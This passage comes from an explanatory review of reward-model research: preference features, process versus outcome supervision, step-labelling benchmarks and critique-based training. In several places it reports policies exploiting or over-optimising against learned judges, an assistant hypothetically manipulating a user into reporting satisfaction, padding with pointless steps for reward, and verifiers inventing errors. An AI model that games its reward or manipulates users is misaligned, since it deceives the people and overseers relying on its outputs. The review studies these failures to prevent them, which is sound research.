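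Across seven datasets, predictions based on these features achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over random guessing. On Chatbot Arena, structured formatting raised the predicted win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. The refusals were often appropriate responses to toxic requests, and the answers preferred over them were often unsafe.

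Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 Arena labels in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy at choosing safe answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (random choice would give 25%), and its other abilities did not noticeably decline. Once someone has identified a shared bias, a developer can correct it without collecting new labels.

Some annotators in Community Alignment also wrote down their reasons, which the method never used. A language model judged that 60.4% of these reasons matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This is good evidence that the features reflect things people notice. But the features are only correlated with choices, and the researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and programming, so the method can't recover why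 a solution was wrong.

Another approach makes the reward model itself easier to interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose score depends on features that a language model can label, such as structured calculation and ethical considerations.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) add common sense about why people choose things to a preference model. If a student picks Brown University over Penn State, most people would guess that small classes had something to do with it, not alphabetical order. A standard preference model doesn't separate plausible reasons from other differences between the options. The researchers asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, condensed these into ten dimensions, and let the preference model use only those.

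They tested this on about 900 people, who each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. The meaningful dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than ten random dimensions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. But random dimensions are a weak baseline. A standard statistical method that picks the ten directions in which the options vary most did about as well as the meaningful dimensions for films, though not for dilemmas. Preferences in chatbot training may also be harder to summarize, since the meaningful dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among language models' answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films. The researchers didn't test the dimensions on people's choices between such answers.

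In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a whole reward function. The "failures" in the title are preference pairs that the reconstructed reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, not failed attempts at a task by people or models. Their method gives these pairs extra weight.

The researchers trained small models to write less toxic text, so they knew the true reward. They then tried to infer that reward from pairs of answers written before and after the training. Retraining an original model with the inferred reward reduced toxicity to about 6%, compared with 9% for the usual reconstruction method and 4% for the true reward.

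The evidence is less clear on whether the reconstruction was more faithful. In Patel and colleagues' results, the version that found its own difficult pairs ended up farther from the true reward than the comparable standard method (0.82 against 0.71), although they write that it came closest. A version that used known toxicity labels to find the difficult pairs did better, at 0.63. Information from outside the comparisons seems to have helped most with recovering the true reward behind them.

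### Are people's own reasons any better?

A stated reason can rule out explanations that a choice leaves open. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of a mushroom forager who says they prefer one mushroom because of its colour and shape. This also suggests that weight didn't matter, which the choice alone couldn't show.

But the reason a person gives for a choice may be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a long line of psychological research suggesting that people often can't observe what caused their judgments and offer a plausible theory instead. In a 2005 experiment, people even explained choices they hadn't made. If people who compare poems explain their choices this badly, a model trained on the explanations could fail to learn the taste that made the choices valuable.

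PRISM participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the chosen answer did on that quality (standardised association 0.55), but had little association with how much longer the chosen answer was (0.05). Someone who says "I chose it because it was informative" may be reporting a real impression without knowing how much the answer's length contributed to it. Participants rated both influence and quality after the conversation, so some may also have adjusted one rating to fit the other.

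Wojtowicz and colleagues tested whether people's comments improve predictions. After each choice, some participants saw three proposed inferences about their tastes and could keep or remove each one. For moral dilemmas, this improved predictions by 4.5 percentage points over those made with the ten dimensions. For films it made no reliable difference, although participants still preferred the summaries of their taste that used their comments. Letting people adjust the inferences on a five-level scale improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. The comments helped most after only a few choices, and less as people made more.

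Specific complaints may be more reliable than general reasons. In PRISM, people who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less in their ratings, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. The relative importance they gave the seven qualities didn't predict this. Adding such requests to a model of everyone's ratings improved its predictions of individual choices by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better model with no personal information improved them by 1.11. However, the program that searched the comments for these requests missed roughly four out of five, so a more careful reading might have found more.

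## Is it better to mark the wrong step than the wrong answer?

A reward model trained on feedback for each step (process supervision) usually finds errors in reasoning better than one trained on feedback for the final answer alone (outcome supervision). In OpenAI's best-known experiment on this question, it also picked correct solutions more often. The benefit is less clear when the reward model is used to train another model, and DeepSeek tried step rewards for R1 and dropped them.

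### From step labels to a score

An outcome reward model reads a problem and a complete solution, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model makes an estimate after every step. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), where q is the problem and x_t is step t, it computes

p_t = PRM([q, x_1, …, x_(t−1)], x_t)

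This is the estimated probability that step t is correct, given everything before it.

To train such a model, someone has to label the steps of many solutions. For the solver who answered $80 instead of $75, a labeller would mark steps 1 and 2 "correct" and step 3 "incorrect", because step 3 is where the solver took the cut from the old price. Labellers usually stop at the first error. Step 4, $100 − $20 = $80, is valid arithmetic on a wrong number, so either label would be reasonable.

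The loss for one solution is a sum over its labelled steps:

loss = −sum of log(probability the model gave to the step's label)

Step 3 adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a 10% chance of being correct, and 2.30 if the model gives it a 90% chance.

Comparing two solutions requires a single score for each. The usual choice is to multiply the step probabilities, which gives the estimated chance that every step is correct. Another is to take the lowest one. With invented but plausible numbers, the calculation looks like this:

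| Solution ends in | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| $75 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The product slightly penalises long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.98 each come to 0.67, although every one of them looks safe.

The simplest use of these scores is best-of-N selection. A model writes N solutions to a problem, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The model that writes the solutions doesn't change.

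The scores can also serve as rewards in training, which can then discourage step 3 of the $80 solution and encourage the first two steps, instead of treating all four alike. Step rewards can catch the mistake of a solver who reaches $75 by reading the 25% discount as $25 off.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision at DeepMind, using the school word problems in GSM8K. They measured how often a model's final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step, which they called trace error. For example, one model correctly answered that someone uses 12 face masks in two days, after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

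For the step labels, annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that had to be undone to reach the correct solution. After the researchers removed unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had labels for 1,560 solutions.

Some models learned by imitating the human-written solutions in GSM8K, which Uesato and colleagues counted as process supervision. Others started from five worked examples in the prompt, then trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer. At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

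| Training | Selection | Wrong final answer | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
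| Human solutions, then process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, imitating good solutions made little difference to final answers but nearly halved trace error. That improvement isn't evidence for marking mistakes, because the human solutions were correct from the start. The last four rows compare step labels with answer labels more directly, and the results are almost the same. The trace error figures are also imprecise. Two annotators checked each solution, and the 4.4% would be 0.6% if both had to object for it to count as an error, or 8.3% if either objection were enough.

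One reason for the similar results is that the outcome reward model had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions after each step agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the whole answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong reasoning seldom leads to a right answer. In other areas, bad behaviour can produce a good result, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

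They also tried the models on pre-algebra problems from a different dataset, MATH. All of them got 60% to 70% of the answers wrong, with no noticeable trend by type of supervision.

### PRM800K

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with a stronger model (GPT-4), far more labels, and harder problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition questions.

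The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were valid but misleading, unhelpful or trivial. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a single method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. The researchers kept testing them afterwards and removed those whose quality dropped too far.

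In the first phase, labellers judged several alternatives for each next step and could write their own if all were bad. This was slow, and they spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. In the second phase, which supplied about 95% of the labels, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first step they marked negative.

The researchers mostly chose to label solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model. The model had to be mistaken about at least one step in each one, so a label was likely to teach it something. In a later simulation, choosing solutions at random took about 2.6 times as much data to get the same results as a similar selection method. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

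GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions for each of 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues report that the process reward model picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. Rating each solution by its lowest step score instead of the product of its step scores gave 77.6%, so the choice between these two methods hardly mattered.

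The gap between the reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse with more solutions to choose from, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that it scored highly. This is over-optimisation through selection, without any training of the policy. The process reward model didn't show this over-optimisation on these problems.

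These figures don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the outcome reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions, picked at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions for every reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large process reward model stood in for people and labelled the solutions in two ways:

- Step labels up to the first error
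- One label for the whole solution, which counted as correct only if every step was

A third set of labels came from checking the final answer. Step labels gave the best reward models at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Whole-solution labels from the large model came second, ahead of final-answer checks.

This experiment is the best evidence that it helps to know where an error is. The first two sets of labels came from the same judge and differed only in whether they showed where the first mistake was. Comparing the second and third sets shows the separate harm of rewarding right answers with wrong reasoning. But the labels came from a model that had learned to judge steps, so the experiment doesn't include the mistakes and disagreements of human labellers.

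Lightman and colleagues think their results are compatible with those of Uesato and colleagues. In their own experiment, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels worked better as the numbers of both grew.

They also tested the large reward models on recent exam questions, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Outcome reward model | Process reward model | Majority vote |
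|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The AMC exams are maths competitions of the kind that MATH draws on, so their questions were new but familiar in style. The process reward model led by only three or four questions on them. Its lead was larger in calculus, chemistry and physics, which the labels didn't cover and where the outcome reward model did worse than a simple vote. With 45 to 60 questions per exam, the individual gaps are uncertain, but the process reward model led on every exam. Judging steps seems to have transferred to new subjects better than judging whole solutions.

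Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use either reward model to train GPT-4. Their results therefore show that step labels make a reward model better at selecting answers, but not whether they make it better for training.

### Marking parts of ordinary answers

Most answers outside mathematics don't have a chain of steps, but people can still mark the passage that contains a fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had annotators highlight the faulty spans in long answers to factual questions and label each by type. The researchers then trained three reward models. One scored parts of sentences for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, another scored sentences for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information.

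During reinforcement learning, the policy received each score at the end of the text it applied to. It made fewer factual errors than a policy trained on ordinary preference labels. Unlike a single preference score, the separate scores also let the researchers change how much each fault counted, for example to get shorter answers. Missing information still needed a score for the whole answer, since there was no passage to highlight.

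### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) describes a way to label steps automatically when the final answer is known. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer becomes the step's score. Suppose a model writes eight continuations after each step of the $80 solution:

| Continue after | Reach $75 | Score | Label if one success is enough |
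|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 5 of 8 | 0.625 | Correct |
| Step 2 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | Correct |
| Step 3 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | Correct |
| Step 4 | 0 of 8 | 0 | Incorrect |

One continuation after step 3 corrected the mistake, so step 3 counts as correct and the first error appears to be in step 4. A stricter rule would fix this example but would mark more correct steps as wrong on hard questions. If a model succeeds only 5% of the time even from a correct step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66. Even the lenient rule, which requires only one success, would mark that correct step as wrong about two times in three.

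These labels were still useful. *Math-Shepherd* reports that step-by-step PPO raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. Also using the reward model to select answers raised accuracy to 89.1% and 43.5%. The method saves human labour but requires generating many extra solutions, and *SCAN* (2025) identifies heavy computation and noisy labels as its two main problems.

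*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models find errors in 3,400 solutions, written by twelve models, to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level questions. Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the earliest error in each solution or found it free of errors. At least three experts had to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of solutions because five experts couldn't reach that majority. Even these experts hesitated on the hard problems until the researchers gave them reference solutions.

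Their labels show how much a final-answer check can miss. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% had a wrong step on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two olympiad sets. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but the pattern suggests that Uesato and colleagues' assumption about mathematics holds mainly for easy problems.

*ProcessBench* scores a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones, so a judge that approves everything gets zero. A 7-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5. The best open process reward model they tested scored 42.1, and the model from *Math-Shepherd* scored 31.5.

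Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, looked into the reasons. They belong to the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, which also made *ProcessBench*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from three sources:

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Correct answers, best of 8 |
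|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgment | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data. Its advantage was greatest on the hardest problems, where it scored 44.3, compared with 19.8 for the model trained on continuations. On GSM8K it scored lower, at 68.2 against 74.0. The human labels, from PRM800K, covered only MATH problems, so they transferred well to harder questions. However, the solutions in PRM800K came from a different model, and OpenAI had selected them for being hard to judge, which may account for some of the difference. Comparing the language model's labels with those from continuations is fairer, because both sets covered the same solutions.

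The last column shows the opposite ranking, with small differences, and a majority vote scored higher than all three, at 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that best-of-N tests count only final answers, so a judge loses a point when it correctly rejects a right answer with faulty reasoning. The model trained on human labels found the error in 38.2% of such solutions, while one trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s public labels found it in 3.8%.

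They also argue that the share of successful continuations from a step predicts the final result rather than measuring whether the step is correct, so a recoverable mistake can score higher than a correct step on a difficult path. These predictions overlap from step to step, so multiplying them is wrong. For selecting answers, the last step's score alone worked best with models trained on continuations, while the product of the step scores or the lowest step score worked better with models trained on human or model judgments.

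Combining the two automatic methods helped. Zhang and colleagues kept only the roughly 40% of solutions for which the language model and the continuations gave the same location for the error. Training on these worked about as well as training on all of the language model's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter model, trained on more data filtered this way, scored 73.5 on *ProcessBench*. It also reached 67.6% correct answers, more than the majority vote.

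Their 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3, about twice the 38.9 of an outcome reward model of the same size. But when each model chose among eight answers, it was right 69.3% of the time and the outcome reward model 68.9%. Eight answers leave limited room for improvement, because all eight were wrong on a quarter of the problems and a small pool contains few wrong answers that a reward model might mistake for correct ones. Choosing among OpenAI's 1,860 solutions was a much harder test. A developer who picks from a few answers may gain little from knowing where the errors are.

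A more recent comparison also favours real step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained on pseudo-labels scored very low on *ProcessBench*. The paper's method improved on ordinary step-label training, but the Qwen model, which was trained on a much larger set of step labels, had the best overall result.

### The case for checking only the answer

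The *DeepSeek-R1* report lists process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, their correctness is hard to judge, since automatic labels may be poor and manual labeling doesn't scale. Third, policies learn to exploit the reward models, so developers have to keep retraining them, which takes computing power and complicates the training process. DeepSeek found these models good at ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the extra computation.

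The report gives no figures for this comparison, so it's impossible to tell how good DeepSeek's step labels were. The third reason would apply even if the labels were good. Selecting from a fixed set of outputs can only expose the judge's mistakes on those outputs, while training can change the policy until it produces new outputs that the judge gets wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same objection, that a learned step judge reintroduces the weakness developers removed when they began using programs to check final answers.

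There is also a theoretical argument that step labels may be unnecessary. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions outcome labels are about as informative as step labels. The idea is that a learner can infer step scores from the total scores of whole attempts. Suppose one attempt consists of steps A and B and scores 1, while another consists of A and C and scores 0. Then B must be worth one point more than C, although nobody scored either step. With enough overlapping attempts, a learner can find step scores that add up to the observed totals and train on those.

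Their bound on the error in a policy's estimated reward is, up to a constant,

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored attempts, |R| is the number of possible reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the new policy's behaviour. Each step in each situation has a ratio of how often the new policy takes it to how often it occurs in the data, and C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy takes a step in 20% of its attempts and it appears in 1% of those in the data, C is at least 20.

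Earlier analyses generally depended on a similar ratio for whole attempts, which can be enormous. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 independent steps becomes 2²⁰, or about a million, for the whole attempt. The proof's main achievement is replacing this with the ratio for single steps. Longer attempts still increase the amount of data the bound requires, but the increase is moderate by comparison. With the same C, doubling the number of steps multiplies the required number of attempts by eight.

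The result depends on two assumptions that often fail for language models. One is that the outcome equals the sum of the true step scores. If the aim is sound reasoning, a final-answer check breaks this assumption whenever a wrong method gives the right answer, as it did for the solver who took $25 off.

Attempts also have to pass through the same situations, as chess games can reach the same position by different moves. For a language model, the situation is normally the whole text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never share a situation after that. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the step ratio then becomes essentially the same as the ratio for the whole attempt. A learner that recognises that two differently worded steps both mean "the price is now $100" could regain some of the overlap, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

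They suggest that any practical advantage of step labels probably comes from weak algorithms rather than from a lack of information in outcome labels. That may be right for games and robots. For text, the theorem doesn't rule out a lack of information, and it doesn't account for the result of OpenAI's controlled experiment.

Jia and colleagues also prove that training on automatic step labels can produce a worse policy if the success rates are used directly as rewards. The change in the success rate from one step to the next is a safe reward if the estimates are accurate. Suppose the model solves the $80 problem 60% of the time from the start. The rates in the earlier table then give changes of +0.025, +0.125, −0.625 and −0.125, which add up to −0.6. In every attempt, the total equals the final result (here 0) minus the starting rate, so the policy can't raise its total without reaching more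 right answers. If it received the rates themselves, it could collect extra reward by adding harmless but pointless steps.

### Verifiers that write out their checking

The process reward models above score each step immediately after reading it. Another kind of judge, called a generative verifier, writes out its reasoning first. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues tested ordinary language models in this role by asking them to name the earliest error in each solution. The best judge was o1-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length and which could work through the problems itself. It scored 87.9 on *ProcessBench*, and GPT-4o scored 61.9. Both beat the model trained on PRM800K, though neither had special training for the task.

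*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training signals by how much of a written judgment they keep, and puts process supervision between full critiques and a single score. Generative verifiers don't fit neatly into this order, because they write a diagnosis and then often reduce it to a label.

Researchers have since trained such verifiers with reinforcement learning. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a judge to reason about each step and rewards it for correct verdicts. It derives the step labels by continuing the solution from different steps and checking the final answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. Its verifier writes out its reasoning, marks each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Only this last prediction is rewarded, but step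 checking also improves because accurate checks help the verifier predict the outcome. Uesato and colleagues saw a similar effect in 2022, when a reward model trained on final answers also learned to judge steps.

A verifier can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, for example by inventing an error in a solution that happens to be wrong. According to *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026), DeepSeek's later model DeepSeekMath-V2 uses meta-verification, which checks the verifier's criticism as well as the solution, to make verifiers more faithful. After R1, DeepSeek had therefore returned to judging the reasoning itself, with a verifier that explains its verdicts. *OmniVerifier-C1* also notes that most generative verifiers still end in a yes-or-no decision, which gives the policy little guidance. It proposes separate graded scores for different aspects of the output.

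Several recent training methods rely first on the final-answer check and use step scores where it fails. *VeriGate* (2026) uses a process reward model to judge steps only when every attempt in a group gets the answer wrong, since GRPO would otherwise learn nothing from that group. This gives the policy fewer chances to exploit the step judge, but it relies on the judge for the problems that are hardest for the policy, and judges on *ProcessBench* were weakest on hard problems. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a programming method that does the reverse and rewards good reasoning only if the finished program is correct. The policy then gets no reward for persuasive reasoning that produces a faulty program, but it also learns nothing from the useful parts of a failed attempt.

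Step supervision is also spreading to agents, which search the web, edit code or use other tools over many steps. It's often unclear whether an agent's individual action was right, since a search that finds nothing may still have been sensible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces a learned judge with programs that check whether a step meets conditions declared in advance.

*Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) combines an outcome reward with task-specific checks. Its verifier searches the source for the relevant passage when the question is about a document, reruns the developers' tests for code, and checks numerical equalities for mathematics. These checks are hard to fool, but they catch only some errors. Every equation in the $80 solution is true, so an equality check would pass every step, and only the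 outcome reward would register the failure.

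## What does a written explanation of an error add?

A written explanation of an error can make a judge harder to fool. It can also help a model correct a failed attempt and then learn from the corrected version. But in the experiments with the largest gains, the critic was a much stronger model than the learner, so its explanations may have passed on some of its ability as well as identifying the error.

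### Explaining scores to the judge

Ye and Benton looked for a way to train on tasks with no answer key without asking an expert about every answer. Their experts were language models. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed plans for AI safety experiments by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Each assessment contained a long critique and a score out of 100. A cheaper judge, made from the same model as the policy, learned from a limited number of these assessments and scored the answers during training.

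Over-optimisation against this judge was the main risk, so every few hundred steps Ye and Benton collected assessments of the policy's latest answers and updated the judge. When they restarted a policy from scratch, the updated judges could bring it to full performance, but a judge trained only on the original model's stories couldn't.

They defined full performance as what each policy achieved when trained directly on the expert's scores. This training took on the order of 100,000 assessments and raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that gain was achieved by methods that used fewer assessments.

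| What the judge learned from | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the expert | 8% of the gain | 39% of the gain |
| A rubric based on assessments | Up to 35%, with 1/50 of the assessments | About 35%, with 1/30 |
| Fine-tuning on fewer assessments | About 80%, with as little as 1/20 | 100%, with 1/10 |
| Fine-tuning on more assessments | 100%, with 1/3 | 100% |

To make the rubric, the expert model read ten answers with their assessments and wrote marking instructions for the judge. The rubric helped with stories, but for plans it was no better than giving the judge no feedback. Fine-tuning the judge to write the expert's whole critique and then the score worked far better on both tasks.

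To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the scores alone, using as many assessments as the judge that had achieved the full gain. Each update brought the new judge back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps, and a few hundred steps after the update the agreement had collapsed again.

This is good evidence for written feedback, but the scores-only judge had no critiques to learn from and also gave its score without first reasoning in writing. Testing a judge that learned only from scores but could still reason in writing would separate the two effects. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

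Their opposite test, which gave the judge the expert's critiques but not the scores, is less ambiguous. They had the judge write its own assessments, discarded any that mentioned the critique, and then trained the judge to write such assessments without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gain, the same as when the judge also saw the scores, so the critiques seem to have contained nearly everything useful in the scores.

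Even the smallest of these successful set-ups began with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 at each update. A person spending 20 minutes on each assessment would need 1,000 hours for the first batch alone.

### Judges that learn from people's comments

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses critiques written by people, taken from the HelpSteer3 dataset. It studies AI judges that read two answers, write a critique and name the better one. Developers usually reward such a judge for naming the right answer, but with only two options it can often be right by luck. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. For a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on preference labels, the figure was 44%.

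One such judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution, but praised both as factually correct. The human critic had pointed out that the worse answer got the history wrong. Training on the label alone would reward this judge's critique in full.

The researchers instead give the judge no reward for a wrong choice, 1 for a right one, and a bonus if the main points of its critique also match those of the human critique. A language model, GPT-5 mini, compares the two critiques. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini correctly told sound critiques from flawed ones only 49% of the time when asked directly, but 86% of the time when given a human critique for comparison. Human critiques therefore also let a fairly cheap model check the judge's reasons.

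Most of the training data had no human critiques, so another model learned to predict the bonus from the examples that did. Averaged over seven tests, the resulting 7-billion-parameter judge chose correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the same judge trained without the bonus. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.)

The gain was larger when the judges were used to train another model. Each judge guided 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and four language models then compared the two resulting policies' answers. On average, they preferred the policy trained with the judge that had learned from human critiques 52% of the time, preferred the other 39% of the time, and called the rest ties. The preferred policy also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain its success.

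The judge trained with human critiques also used words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, while the judge trained on labels alone used "comprehensive" and "clear" more often.

If the judge finds a real error that the person missed, its critique won't match the person's comment, so the judge gets no bonus and the critique counts as flawed. Some of Gemini's 26% may be cases like this.

The training data for OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, avoids this uncertainty. People inserted bugs into code and then described them, so they knew exactly what was wrong. Planted bugs may differ, though, from the mistakes a model makes by itself. Tayal and colleagues list CriticGPT among the specialised critics that do better than a general model asked to criticise its own work.

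### From a comment to a better answer

Critiques can also be used to train the policy. The simplest method is to have a model revise its answer in response to a comment, then fine-tune the model on the revision. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, using only 100 comments they wrote themselves on summaries of Reddit posts. They had InstructGPT write 20 revisions of each summary, used a program to pick the one closest in meaning to the comment, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the chosen revisions.

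Readers preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time. For a model trained on InstructGPT's original summaries, the figure was 44%. The test covered 100 posts, so each figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

The researchers also asked InstructGPT to revise its summaries without giving it any comment. Only 15% of these revisions fixed at least one of the faults the researchers had noted, compared with 72% when the model saw the comment and a program chose the best revision. InstructGPT could usually fix faults that someone pointed out, but it seldom found them on its own.

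The follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), was much larger. For each of 5,000 summaries, hired annotators commented on the most important shortcoming, compared two other summaries of the same post, and wrote an ideal summary. Collecting this data and running the human evaluations cost $40,000.

With only 100 comments, training on the revisions now did no better than training on the original summaries, so the earlier result may have been partly luck. The method improved steadily with more comments, and at every size it worked at least as well as training on the annotators' ideal summaries. This is useful because writing a comment takes less effort than writing a good summary.

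Combining comments with comparisons worked better than using either alone. The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to choose among 64 summaries written by the model trained on revisions. Readers preferred the chosen summaries to the annotators' own 50.8% of the time.

In both papers, only the largest models could use comments reliably. In the later paper, models were told to remove particular offensive words from a sentence. GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters did so 8.2% of the time. This was a serious limitation in 2022, but models with 8 billion parameters can now revise their answers well enough for this kind of training.

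Another early method changed the format of the feedback without adding any information to it. *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) put both answers from a comparison into one training text, with the worse answer first, labelled "Bad:", and then the better answer, labelled "Good:". The model learned to predict the answers but not the labels. To get a good answer, a user adds "Good:" to the prompt. Labellers preferred its summaries to those of a model trained with RLHF by 45% to 31%, with the rest ties.

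A program produced the feedback by turning people's ratings into fixed phrases, which did not diagnose the errors. The improvement therefore came from using the labels differently. A method that trains on written critiques can likewise beat RLHF for reasons unrelated to the critiques' content, so comparisons need to keep the training method the same.

### Highlights with reasons

A more recent experiment combines human criticism with the model's own rewriting. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to read pairs of answers to difficult questions about a document. They chose the better answer, highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons on a list and could add comments. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages per answer.

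Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each revision became the preferred answer in a pair with the version before it, and the model trained on these pairs with methods similar to DPO. An answer with five disliked passages therefore yields five pairs, and the two texts in each pair differ in only one of those passages.

This model reached an Elo rating of 1634 in human comparisons, while a model trained on the annotators' ordinary choices between answers reached 1465. Under Elo, the rating system used in chess, a gap of this size means the higher-rated model should win about 73% of the time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair of answers to highlight, explain and choose, compared with 419 seconds to choose alone. They spent most of the time reading the document and both answers, which they had to do anyway.

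The test was small, with 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. A larger test judged by a language model also favoured the highlights. The number of pairs explains little of the gain, since a model trained on a random subset of the step-by-step pairs still reached 1620 with only as many pairs as the other methods had.

It is less clear how much the explanations contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether Llama could guess what was wrong with a highlighted passage, but they didn't run that test. Their result shows that pointing out faults and rewriting them helps, and the explanations may account for only part of that benefit.

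### Learning to manage without the critic

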